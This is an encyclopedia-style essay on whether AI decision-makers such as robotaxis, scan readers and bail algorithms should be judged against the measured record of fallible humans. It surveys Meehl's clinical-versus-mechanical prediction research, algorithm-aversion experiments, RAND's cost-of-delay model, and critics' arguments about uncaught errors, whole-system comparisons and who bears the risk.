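# Should AI decision-makers be judged against fallible humans? The human-baseline objection and its critics

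## The warning about brittle AI and the reply to it

The human-baseline objection concerns how to judge artificial intelligence (AI) when it makes or helps make decisions that people used to make. AI systems now drive taxis, look for disease in medical scans, estimate whether a defendant will turn up for trial, and sift material for intelligence analysts. Critics warn that these systems fail too unpredictably for such work. The common reply is that drivers, doctors, judges and analysts fail too, so a warning about machine errors proves little until those errors are compared with human ones. The human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same decisions.

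### The warning

Engineers call an AI system brittle when it does well on almost every case its makers try but fails badly on one that looks nearly the same to a person. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asks how a system that outdoes people at advanced mathematics can get a primary-school problem wrong, or answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with another that means the same thing. A person's skill at one task usually tells you something about their skill at similar tasks, but this is often not true of these systems. Doctors who have watched a machine succeed a hundred times therefore know less than they think about how it will do on the next case. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus adds in *Please don’t trust your chatbot for medical advice* that users can't judge an answer by how confident it sounds either, because large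 language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) are "frequently wrong, never in doubt". If such a system makes important decisions, it will eventually fail in a way its users aren't prepared for.

By his own account, Marcus has warned about brittle AI since 2018, most insistently where lives are at stake. During a dispute over whether the US military could use one company's models without restriction, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Code Red for Humanity?* that generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, was nowhere near reliable enough for life-or-death decisions. Cummings (2025), in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, calls for a ban on using it to guide any weapon until someone can model and predict its hallucinations, the false statements it presents as true. The New Lines Institute (2026),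 a think tank, says that complex machine-learning models come with no performance guarantees.

The worry about brittle AI differs from the fear that a superhuman AI will escape control. Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, says he does not worry much about extinction, though he thinks the leading laboratories are already causing harm. The media scholar Nolan Higdon goes further in a polemic in Random Lengths News, *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart—It’s That It’s Stupid* (2026), arguing that AI is not intelligent at all and that the danger lies in putting it in charge anyway. A milder opinion piece in Live Science, *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, argues that the systems to worry about are incomplete ones that pursue narrow objectives.

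The warning does not depend on Higdon's premise, which is hard to reconcile with machines that outdo people at advanced mathematics. A highly skilled system can still be brittle. If anything, its skill makes the brittleness more dangerous, because people hand over decisions to systems that have impressed them.

The reply also doesn't fit every version of the warning equally well. Marcus (2026), in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, wants companies to withdraw programs that act on their own across the internet, just as a car maker would withdraw a car with defective brakes. It is hard to say whose record should serve as the human baseline for these programs, because nobody did their job before them. The objection applies much more clearly to driving, diagnosis, bail and intelligence work, where people make the decisions today and could, at least in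 principle, be scored.

### Three strengths of the reply

The blog post *Stop Comparing AI to Humans Who Do Not Exist, or Nirvana Fallacy* (2026) concedes that AI systems distort things and produce confident nonsense, but replies that critics compare them with a human thinker who is fair, self-aware and open to correction, and no such person exists. The nirvana fallacy is the mistake of rejecting an option because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. Real people reason toward conclusions they already like, revise their memories without noticing, and mistake fluency for truth. This last failing counts against the human baseline, but it is also why a fluent machine's errors get past the people who are supposed to check them.

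People who make this reply tend to switch between three claims, and evidence that would support one is far from enough to support another.

The mildest claim is that perfection is the wrong standard, because a list of machine failures, however long or awful, does not show that the machine is worse than what it would replace. This is very hard to deny. Marcus does not deny that people err, but he argues in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument* that their errors are of a different kind. The claim establishes little, though, since a person can accept it in full, make the comparison, and find that the machine is far worse. It also applies to the defenders of AI, because pointing out that doctors make mistakes too does not show that any particular machine would have avoided those mistakes.

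A stronger claim is that a system that beats people on average should be allowed. This claim requires evidence that the system outperforms people on the same kind of cases it will meet in use. It also requires the principle that the average settles the matter, which many people who accept the evidence doubt. An average can improve while one group of patients does worse than before, or while results get better on ordinary days and much worse on rare bad ones. It also matters which people the machine replaces. A car that outperforms the average driver is a great improvement on a drunk driver but may be no improvement on a careful one.

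The strongest claim is that those who delay such a system share responsibility for the harm that the delay causes. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in *Death by AI*, says this of people who campaign to keep safer driverless cars off the roads, and the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, interviewed by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), spoke of road deaths as a disease on which we ought to have declared war. To get this far, a person needs everything that the claim about averages requires, and then more:

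- The delayed system would really have taken over decisions that people went on to make badly. A driverless taxi that replaces a train journey spares nobody a bad driver.
- The evidence was good at the time of the delay. An official who held a system back when the data were thin is in a different position from one who ignored good data.
- Blocking a remedy makes a person answerable, to some degree, for harm that others then do. Many moral philosophers accept something like this, and many others think the drunk driver carries nearly all of it.

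So a critic could consistently accept that perfection is the wrong standard, doubt that averages settle the matter, and reject the charge about delay. Much of the public argument goes wrong because one side defends the mildest claim while the other attacks the strongest.

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said he suspected that AI models hallucinate less than people do, "but they hallucinate in more surprising ways", according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025). A lower error rate would support the reply, but more surprising errors would be a reason to distrust it. How often a system errs and how surprising its errors are can vary separately, so a fair comparison has to account for both.

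### What a fair comparison has to count

A hypothetical hospital wants to know whether a machine should replace its radiologists in reading lung scans. All the numbers about the hospital are invented.

To score anyone's decisions, the hospital needs the ground truth, meaning the correct answers to check them against. For a suspicious shadow on a lung, that might be a biopsy result. Ground truth is often expensive and sometimes unavailable, since doctors do not biopsy patients whose scans look clean, and a tumour that nobody saw may be discovered years later or never.

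Once the hospital has the ground truth, it can work out an error rate, which is the number of wrong decisions divided by all decisions of that kind. For cars, analysts usually divide by miles driven, because a journey has no natural count of decisions. The error rate means little unless we also know the operating domain, which is the range of places, roads, patients or cases in which a system is allowed to work. Suppose the machine reads only scans of adults, from one make of scanner, and passes the blurred ones to a doctor. Its error rate will look better than the radiologists', who read everything, even if it is no better on the scans that both could read. The human baseline has to come from the machine's operating domain, or the comparison is unfair to the people.

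Severity is the amount of harm that a wrong decision does if nobody corrects it. A false alarm puts a patient through a second scan and a bad week, while a missed tumour may be fatal. Two readers with the same error rate can therefore do very different amounts of harm, and a reader who errs more often can be the safer one if nearly all the errors are false alarms.

The comparison also depends on which people set the baseline. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus compared the models of 2025 with attentive humans and judged that the models fell short. Someone who presses the human-baseline objection will reply that hospitals employ people whose attention fades by the end of a night shift, and that their real record is the one to beat. That seems right to the extent that the machine would be used on the night shift. But actual hospital practice also supports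 the critics, because a radiologist doesn't work alone. A colleague can reread the scan, a surgeon can notice that the picture makes no sense, and the patient can come back and complain. The relevant baseline is therefore the record of the whole system, including these checks.

Those checks are why the idea of an uncaught error matters so much. An uncaught error is a wrong decision that no colleague, appeal or safeguard corrects before it does harm.

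### A machine that errs less and does more harm

Suppose the hospital's radiologists misread 5% of scans, and colleagues and later tests catch 60% of their mistakes in time. The machine misreads only 3%, but the same safeguards catch just 20% of its mistakes. In 10,000 scans, the radiologists would make 500 mistakes, of which 200 would not be caught in time. The machine would make only 300, but 240 of them would not be caught in time.

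| Invented example | Radiologists | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Scans read | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong readings | 500 | 300 |
| Errors caught in time | 300 | 60 |
| Uncaught errors | 200 | 240 |
| Uncaught errors as a share of all scans | 2% | 2.4% |

The machine makes 200 fewer mistakes, but 40 more mistakes reach patients. If the mistakes are equally severe on both sides, the machine makes the hospital more dangerous, even though a vendor could truthfully advertise a 40% cut in the error rate.

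If *e* is the error rate and *c* is the share of errors that someone catches, the rate of uncaught errors is *e* × (1 − *c*). That is 5% × 0.4 = 2% for the radiologists and 3% × 0.8 = 2.4% for the machine. If only a fifth of the machine's errors are caught, its error rate would have to fall below 2.5%, half the radiologists' rate, for patients to be better off.

The hospital could also improve its checks. If its staff caught slightly more than one in three of the machine's mistakes, instead of one in five, the machine would be the safer choice. The machine would also do less total harm, despite making more uncaught errors, if those errors were on average less than five-sixths as harmful as the radiologists' uncaught errors. The example is therefore an argument against settling the question by error rates alone, not against using machines.

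One reason to expect people to catch fewer of a machine's mistakes than a doctor's is that a doctor's uncertainty shows. Mahmud Omar, a research scientist at Mount Sinai Medical Center, told Live Science (*'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*) that an unsure doctor will pause, hedge or order another test, while a language model delivers the wrong answer as confidently as the right one. The doctor's hesitation is a safeguard because it shows colleagues where to look. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, similarly argues that in military uses there is little reason to think that people who double-check an AI system's work can catch every mistake.

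People might also catch a larger share of machine errors than of human ones. Some machine errors are so absurd that a tired nurse would spot them, and a hospital can rerun a machine on last year's scans far more easily than it can retest a radiologist on them. Settling the question takes data, but the share of errors caught is the hardest number in the table to find, because an uncaught error very often goes unrecorded, and laboratory error rates don't measure it.

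### Where the two sides part

Researchers disagree about whether AI beats the people it would replace, and the evidence differs for driverless cars, medical AI and the algorithms that advise judges and analysts. One model used in thousands of clinics may make the same mistake in all of them, whereas thousands of doctors make mostly separate mistakes, and it is unclear how much extra weight that deserves. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that experience helps us guess where people will go wrong but helps far less with machines, which affects how many errors anyone catches. When a driver or a doctor causes harm, the victim usually knows whom to blame, but lawyers and philosophers dispute who should answer for a machine's decision. Even a sound comparison made before a system goes into use can go out of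 date, so a lot depends on whether anyone can keep counting the system's errors.

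## The case for comparing AI with fallible people

Psychologists were debating whether mechanical rules should replace fallible experts long before driverless cars existed. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, trace the debate back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed 20 studies comparing people's forecasts with those of statistical formulas. The forecasts covered subjects as different as academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas did better.

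### From Meehl's formulas to AI

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe two ways of making a prediction from facts about a person. In the clinical method, someone considers the facts, perhaps with colleagues, and forms a judgement, as a parole board does when it reads and discusses a prisoner's file. In the mechanical method, someone puts the facts into a fixed procedure, such as an equation, and takes the result, as an official does when adding up points for age and past convictions. Based on 136 studies, Grove and Meehl judged the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one.

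*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of predictions about human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The mechanical methods did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did substantially better in far fewer. The rest showed no large difference. A tie is still a reason to use a formula, because it costs almost nothing to run, but these results don't support the claim that algorithms always beat experts.

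This research also concerned only one step of a decision, choosing what to do with facts already gathered. A driverless car has to find the facts as well, for example by working out that the shape behind a parked van is a child. The evidence is therefore much stronger for a bail score than for a robot taxi or a chatbot.

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein added that experts disagree with one another far more than people expect. When an insurance company had several underwriters price the same cases, two of them typically differed by 55%, though its executives had expected about 10%. If the size of a premium or a prison sentence depends on who happened to handle the case, the experts' average performance hides how much is left to chance. A formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, though that answer may be wrong. A chatbot may not be as consistent,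 since its answer may change with the wording of the question.

The psychologist Michael Inzlicht applies this literature to today's systems in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*. He was replying to *AI Snake Oil*, a book by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which he reads as a call to abandon predictive AI altogether. His main point is that somebody still has to decide who gets the last intensive-care bed and which prisoner goes free, and the usual replacement for an algorithm is a person's gut feeling.

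Narayanan and Kapoor suggest another replacement, a lottery among the people who pass an initial selection. Inzlicht accepts that a lottery makes sense when nobody can predict much, as may be true of research grants, but thinks it arbitrary for parole. This is a factual disagreement about how accurate the predictions are. If they are only slightly better than chance, a lottery loses little accuracy and treats people more evenly, but if they are much better than chance, it would keep some harmless people in prison and release some dangerous ones.

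Inzlicht also argues that people can find and repair a machine's errors. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues discovered that a healthcare algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used past spending as a stand-in for illness, and they almost eliminated the bias by reformulating the algorithm. Nobody can correct a prejudiced doctor that way. I think Inzlicht is right about that, but someone had to look for the algorithm's bias before it could be fixed.

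### Bloom's argument about the wrong question

In October 2025 a Waymo driverless taxi ran over Kit Kat, a cat well known around one San Francisco bar, and the New York Times ran a front-page story mourning it. In a 2026 essay, Bloom uses the case to ask why people react this way. He accepts that such failures reveal faults that companies should fix, and that they count against the idea that AI is already superintelligent, but he objects to treating them as grounds for taking the product off the streets.

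Journalists and scientists, he says, keep asking whether a machine ever fails, such as whether a Waymo ever runs over a cat or a chatbot ever gives bad medical advice. The answer is nearly always yes, and it tells you almost nothing about what to do. People who want a safe car compare a Honda Civic's record with those of the other cars they might buy, rather than asking whether anyone has ever died in one.

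Bloom blames two failures of rationality for people not asking this about AI. The first is giving vivid cases too much weight. He quotes the self-driving-car safety expert Phil Koopman, who wrote that no statistical analysis can compete with a picture of a child on a sled who was hit by a robot taxi. Bloom agrees that people react like this and thinks they should try to get over it. He borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, who lists scandal after scandal involving cardiologists until the whole profession looks bad. You could make the same list for accountants, so you can't conclude anything about cardiologists in particular until you know whether other professions have fewer scandals.

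The other failure is status quo bias, an undue attachment to the way things already are. To expose it, Bloom asks us to imagine a world where taxis have always been driverless and someone proposes replacing them with taxis driven by people. Newspapers would point out that human drivers get drunk and sometimes assault their passengers. If the change would kill five more people a year in a city like San Francisco, it would need some enormous benefit to justify it, and Bloom doubts that extra jobs would be enough. He asks how we can justify keeping human drivers now if we would refuse to switch to them in that world.

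This kind of reversal test is good at exposing one inconsistency. Someone who would reject the change in both directions, given the same death toll each way, is probably just attached to whatever they have. But Bloom assumes the five deaths, so the thought experiment is not evidence that driverless taxis save lives. It also reverses which option people have experience with, since in the imagined world driverless taxis have been in ordinary use for decades and human drivers are untested. People there could reasonably be wary of human drivers until the evidence came in, and wariness of driverless taxis may be reasonable here for the same reason. Preferring the option with the longer record is not always a bias, but it becomes one if people keep doing it after the evidence has arrived.

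Bloom complains that Marcus summarised four studies of chatbots' medical mistakes without comparing them with doctors' mistakes, and that the New York Times tested chatbots on tax returns without testing a tax-preparation company. That seems fair, but his demand for comparison also applies to the defenders of AI. It seems equally fair to ask why Amodei suspected that AI models hallucinate less than people, since he runs a company that sells them. Testing this would require choosing the people, giving them and the model the same questions, and deciding whether a person who says "I'm not sure, but I think" has made a false statement.

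### Slotkin on the driver we imagine ourselves to be

In July 2026 Slotkin, the neurosurgeon who had compared road deaths to a disease, turned to how differently people judge machines and human drivers. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* contrasts the news coverage of a San Francisco power cut, which left Waymo cars stuck at dark junctions without hurting anyone, with the roughly 115 Americans who die on an average day in crashes involving human drivers. Marc Defant (2026) makes the same point more bluntly in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, writing that "the human driver is the control group" and that this group killed 39,254 people in the United States in 2024.

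Bloom thinks that people end up comparing a new technology with perfection, while Slotkin thinks they compare it with an inflated idea of themselves. Nearly every driver believes they are above average, which psychologists call illusory superiority, so a driverless car has to beat "the driver we imagine ourselves to be". If Bloom is right, no safety record will ever satisfy people, but if Slotkin is right, a good enough record might.

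Slotkin doesn't think statistics alone will persuade people to trust driverless cars. He describes sitting in a Waymo that had stopped behind a builder's skip in January 2026 and finding it hard to shake the feeling that the car was broken. A month earlier, he had publicly called resistance to such cars an ethical failure. He compares his experience with that of hospital patients, who can't judge the quality of an operation and go by what they can see, such as a used bandage on the floor. He thinks companies should measure and report how safe people feel as well as how safe they are.

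Slotkin's opinion piece in the New York Times, which Schneier quotes at length in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, compared driverless cars to a treatment in a medical trial. Researchers stop a trial early when a treatment is working so well that it would be unethical to keep giving other patients a placebo, and Slotkin argued that driverless cars had reached that point. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because trials assign patients to treatments at random, while Waymo chooses the cities and streets where its cars drive. The strength of Slotkin's case therefore depends on how well analysts have matched Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same places.

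I also think that both he and Bloom are too quick to dismiss single cases. Slotkin gives the best counterexample. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver threw a woman into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors company. The car ran her over, then dragged her about 20 feet towards the kerb because it didn't detect her underneath and was programmed to pull over after a collision. In a crash rate, this would count as one more serious injury. The details show a failure that would be very unlikely with an attentive human driver, and that might have happened again in any car running the same software.

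Airbags are a better model for handling such cases. First-generation airbags inflated so forcefully that they killed some people in low-speed crashes, mostly children and small adults sitting close to the dashboard. Regulators kept airbags in cars and allowed manufacturers to make them less forceful. Bloom recommends roughly the same approach, treating deaths as a reason to change a product rather than withdraw it.

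### The cost of waiting

Kalra and Groves, two researchers at the US research institute RAND, tried to put numbers on the harm that delay does. Their report, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), compares a policy of letting people buy driverless cars as soon as the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. It relies on a model that Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe separately. A user of the model has to supply assumptions about:

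- how much people would drive in a future without automated cars, and whether ordinary cars would get safer in that time
- when automated cars go on sale, and how much of the traffic they eventually take over
- whether they lead people to travel more
- how safe they are at first, how fast they improve, and whether owners can upgrade the ones they have already bought

The model then calculates how many people would die each year with and without the cars. Kalra and Groves say that it does not predict any of the inputs.

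RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) examines 500 scenarios. In most of them, introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives in the near term than waiting for the technology to improve, and in all of them it saved more in the long term.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when first sold | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
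| Nearly perfect by | 2035 | 2040 |
| 80% of US miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths in this pair. In a simplified version of the model, the lives saved in a year are roughly *D* × *s* × *i*, where *D* is the number of people who would otherwise have died, *s* is the share of miles that automated cars drive, and *i* is how much safer they are than human drivers. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If automated cars drove 10% of the miles and were 10% safer, they would save 37,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 370 people a year. If they drove 80% of the miles and were 90% safer, they would save more than 26,000.

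Almost all of the benefit therefore comes from reaching the later stage sooner, rather than from the slightly safer cars themselves. That depends on the assumption that cars improve faster when they drive more miles on public roads. RAND defends this on the ground that the cars' software learns from experience of different roads and weather. That is plausible, but developers can also learn from simulations and from test cars with a trained person at the wheel. If those methods alone could produce a nearly perfect car by 2035, regulators could wait until then and lose only the small savings of the early years and a head start in sales, which would result in far fewer than 520,000 additional deaths. But if cars can become nearly perfect only through mass use, regulators who wait for near-perfection might wait for ever.

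The model also leaves out the public's reaction. Kalra warned that a backlash against a crash, even one involving a relatively safe car, could halt the whole industry and so cause the greatest loss of life. She thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect, which is much more cautious than the headline result. Her husband co-founded a driverless-vehicle company and had worked on Google's driverless project. RAND disclosed this and says neither he nor those companies influenced the report.

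A regulator would have trouble applying the 10% rule because, as RAND acknowledged, nobody had an accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. Defant quotes official figures of about 1.19 US road deaths per 100 million miles. If the regulator counted only deaths, a fleet would have to drive roughly 29 billion miles, far enough for human drivers to kill about 350 people, before a 10% improvement stood out from chance at the usual 5% threshold. Waymo has driven a little over 220 million miles.

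Large improvements are much easier to detect than small ones, and injuries are more common than deaths, so Waymo's own figure of 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury, which Slotkin relies on, changes the argument a great deal. If the figure holds up, Waymo's cars have already passed the strictest threshold that Kalra and Groves considered, at least on the roads where they operate. Somebody could then accept that the cars are safe without accepting any claim about the harm done by waiting.

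### Experiments on the double standard

There is good experimental evidence that people react differently to a machine's mistakes than to a person's. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to play an admissions officer and predict how well real business-school students had done, using eight facts about each, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Before the main task, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the right answers, some made 15 forecasts of their own and saw how they did, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's, at a dollar for each forecast that came close enough.

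The model forecast more accurately than people in all five studies. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the studies about students, and 90% to 97% larger in two studies where participants ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Of the 741 participants who saw both human and model forecasts, 610 saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose it, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison. Seeing a person make larger mistakes did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to choose the person. The effect also appeared in a study where participants chose between the model and a stranger, so vanity doesn't fully explain it.

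Dietvorst and colleagues had seen weaker results in similar studies before the first airline experiment, so they sensibly repeated it with about a thousand people. The effect held up, but it isn't a fixed feature of human psychology. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. In later experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, the aversion disappeared as the AI error that participants heard about got smaller or the human error got larger.

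In the first of three studies in *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) analysed the answers of 1,745 Americans from a nationally representative panel. Half said how much safer than the average human driver a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it, and half answered the same question about a human Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average. People demanded more of the car than of the human driver, but the gap was clear only at high levels of safety, where 75% or 90% of crashes would be prevented.

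Participants also estimated what share of crashes would disappear if all Americans drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. The safer people thought their own driving was, the safer they required the car to be, and this self-assessment predicted their answers better than age or sex did. That fits Slotkin's account better than Bloom's, since most of these people had a standard that a very good machine could meet. In the third study, the researchers tried to correct people's view of their own driving and found the bias hard to change.

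### Whether the people in the experiments were wrong

In the forecasting studies, many participants were wrong by their own standards. They wanted the bonus, and in the first study the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own forecasts. They also believed that people improve with practice, but in the second study the human forecasters' average error was 29.1 percentiles during practice, with feedback after every attempt, and 28.6 afterwards.

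Even so, some of the lost confidence was a sensible correction. Participants in the large airline study who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. Those who had seen it at work expected about 15. People's expectations of themselves also halved, from about 17 states to 8, once they had tried the task, so on this measure they treated the model and themselves alike. But most of those who were equally confident in the model and the human still bet on the human, which is hard to justify.

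A person who sees a real AI system fail is in a different position from these participants, because nobody has arranged for the machine to be the better choice. They may have seen three good answers and one terrible one, and they have no record of its errors. The participants also risked at most a few dollars, and mistakes in the forecasts harmed no one. These studies show that people can reject a better machine, but they don't show that someone who refuses a particular diagnostic system is doing so.

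A less obvious problem with the driving survey is that most drivers can be safer than average. Imagine 100 drivers, of whom 90 have half a crash each per decade and 10 have five and a half each. Together they have 100 crashes, an average of one each, so 90 of them are twice as safe as average. If a few drunk or reckless people cause a large share of crashes, a careful driver who turns down a car that is 10% safer than average is making a good decision. In Shariff and colleagues' second study, people ranked themselves against other drivers, a scale on which no more than half can be in the top half, and they still overrated themselves. So illusory superiority is real, but the 66% figure probably exaggerates it.

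Whether someone would ride in a self-driving car is also a separate question from whether the car should be allowed. A cautious driver could choose never to ride in a robot taxi and still want them on the road, because they may replace drunk drivers who could hit her when she crosses the street.

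## The case for holding AI to a different standard

People who press the human-baseline objection often start from the fact that people are biased too. The computer scientist Robin Hill often encounters the argument that because AI systems and people both show bias, we should use AI systems. In *Observation of Bias*, a blog post for Communications of the ACM, Hill accepts that people are biased but argues that the conclusion needs a further premise. That premise might be that AI systems reach fewer biased conclusions than people do, or that engineers can eventually rid them of bias. Hill thinks either may be true but that nobody has established either.

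She then notices that her own view has the same flaw, since the fact that AI systems and people both show bias doesn't entail that we should use people either. So she adds two premises, that AI systems don't recognise their own bias and that people sometimes do. By people she means clerks reviewing paperwork, institutions investigating their own practices, and a society that looks at the results. She admits that people can be painfully slow to recognise their bias, as they were in the American struggle for civil rights.

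Her premises support a weaker conclusion than the one she draws. The people who notice a bias are often not the people who made the biased decisions, and Obermeyer's team found the fault in the healthcare algorithm from outside. That is a good reason to have people examine decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. It is a reason to have people make the decisions only if bias is easier to notice when they do, which may be true but needs separate evidence.

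### Comparing whole systems

Like the radiologists in the hypothetical hospital, other decision-makers work among people who can prevent or correct their mistakes. A lawyer can argue against a judge's bail decision beforehand, a higher court can reverse it, and someone is accountable for the decision. Doctors can lose their licences, and insurers charge drivers more after a crash.

Phil Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines a city where every car drives as well as the average licensed 18-year-old. The cars might have no specific defect that a regulator could order the maker to fix, yet the roads could become much more dangerous. Americans tolerate 18-year-old drivers because there are fairly few of them, they mature within a few years, and other drivers compensate for their mistakes. None of these reasons would apply to a fleet of cars that merely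 matched them. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, add that the industry's safety standards assume a person is supervising the vehicle, so removing the driver greatly increases what safety engineers have to consider.

Critics are right to insist on comparing whole systems, but they can't assume that the human one will do better. AI tools are often added to existing institutions instead of replacing them. A defendant can still appeal a decision that a judge made with the help of a risk score, so the fair comparison is between courts that use the score and courts that don't. Human institutions also work less well in practice than their formal rules suggest. In common-law countries, a judge may settle on a fair outcome and then search for a precedent to justify it, so an appeal court reviews the justification without ever seeing the original reason.

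Machines also have their own safeguards. Defant points out that a person who drives past a stopped school bus may learn nothing from it, while a properly tested software update can correct thousands of cars at once. An opinion piece in Streetsblog calls for regulators to test the people around a robotaxi along with the car, checking what a remote helper may authorise, whether the company logs those authorisations, and how a police officer can override the car when its usual rules don't fit the situation.

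### Other ways to improve on the present

Most arguments for deploying AI compare it with leaving things as they are. David Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, doubts that crash data favour robotaxis, and argues that even if they do, there are better ways to prevent road deaths. Americans are several times more likely to die in a collision than people in other rich countries, where nearly all drivers are also human. This is strong evidence that a country can do far better than the American baseline without AI.

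Zipper also worries that comfortable robotaxis will persuade people to travel more, so that deaths per person rise even as deaths per mile fall. If automated cars did all the driving and were safer than people by a proportion *s*, total deaths would rise once driving grew by more than *s* / (1 − *s*). For cars that are 10% safer, an 11% increase in driving cancels the benefit. For cars that are 50% safer, driving would have to double. If cars cut deaths by 94%, the reduction Waymo claims for crashes causing serious injury, people would have to drive nearly seventeen times as much as they do now. The worry is therefore serious at RAND's 10% threshold and close to irrelevant if cars in general turn out as safe as Waymo says its own are. Extra journeys also benefit the people who make them, as a reader pointed out under Koopman's essay. Hardly anyone wants a strictly enforced limit of 40 miles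 per hour on interstate highways, even though it would prevent crashes.

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes hypothetical automated cars with a death rate 10% lower than that of ordinary traffic. The whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, and the computer drives worse than a person would in the same car. The automated cars are safer than ordinary traffic, but a person driving a new car would be safer still. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Noah Goodall, who estimated that early users of one driver-assistance feature crashed about 11% more often with it on than with it off. That feature needed a human supervisor, so the estimate is weak evidence about driverless taxis, but it shows that the scenario is plausible.

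An alternative is a reason to reject an AI system only if someone would adopt it and the system prevents that. Banning robotaxis, for example, does not build pedestrian crossings. A reader of Understanding AI claimed that a tenth of the investment in automated vehicles would transform public transport, but private investors who couldn't fund automated vehicles would probably not fund buses instead. Automated vehicles and public transport might even help each other. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, suggests that some long-standing transport policies may become politically viable once robotaxis are common, and it proposes regulation to deal with the congestion and pollution they cause.

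The argument has more force in hospitals and courts, where the alternatives often come out of the same budget. A hospital that buys software to read scans may have to cut a radiologist's post to pay for it. A court could use the money it would spend on a risk score to remind defendants of their court dates, which might achieve more than predicting who will miss them.

### Who bears the risk

A fall in total deaths can leave some people in more danger than before. Koopman imagines robotaxis whose affluent passengers never die, while pedestrians die at three times the present rate. Around 7,500 pedestrians died on American roads in 2022. If that number tripled and everyone else on the roads were perfectly safe, total deaths would fall from 40,000 a year to about 22,600, but some 15,000 more pedestrians would die each year so that other people could ride more safely. A 2020 European Commission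 report, which Koopman and Widen cite, recommended that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm to road users falls.

A rule that automated vehicles must not increase risk for any group of road users is too strict if taken literally. Anyone who divides road users finely enough will find a group that does worse, if only by chance, such as cyclists in one district on wet evenings. The rule also protects the present distribution of risk, including the risk from drunk drivers, which pedestrians didn't choose either. Koopman's own version is better because he objects only to a substantial increase in risk for an identifiable group.

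In another of Koopman's thought experiments, all cars become driverless and deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but every victim is a child in a marked school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He says he doesn't expect anything like this to happen, but uses it to predict that headlines about the children would drown out the 30,000 lives saved. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, he similarly predicts that people will ask of each crash whether they would have avoided it themselves, and will give the company almost no credit for the crashes that never happened.

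He is probably right about the headlines, but predicting public anger doesn't show that the anger is justified. Bloom would call it the same mistake about vivid cases on a larger scale. A better reason to be angry about the children is that deaths that are all alike almost certainly have a common cause, which engineers could fix, and they could keep the cars away from schools until they had. The realistic alternative to losing 10,000 children is a car that stops at red lights, and a company can't excuse its failure to build one by pointing to the drunk drivers its cars have replaced. If no repair were possible, the choice would be between 10,000 deaths and 40,000, and rejecting the cars would be much harder to defend.

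### Explanations and the double standard

Philosophers have also disputed whether AI should have to explain its decisions better than people do. In 2018 a committee of the UK's House of Lords said that an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life should not be used unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions, even if that meant delay. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that such demands hold AI to an unrealistically high standard, because people don't meet it. A judge who refuses bail gives reasons but can't describe the mental processes behind the refusal, and those reasons may not be the real ones. A loan officer might sincerely cite an applicant's finances when the decision depended mostly on the applicant's smart clothes.

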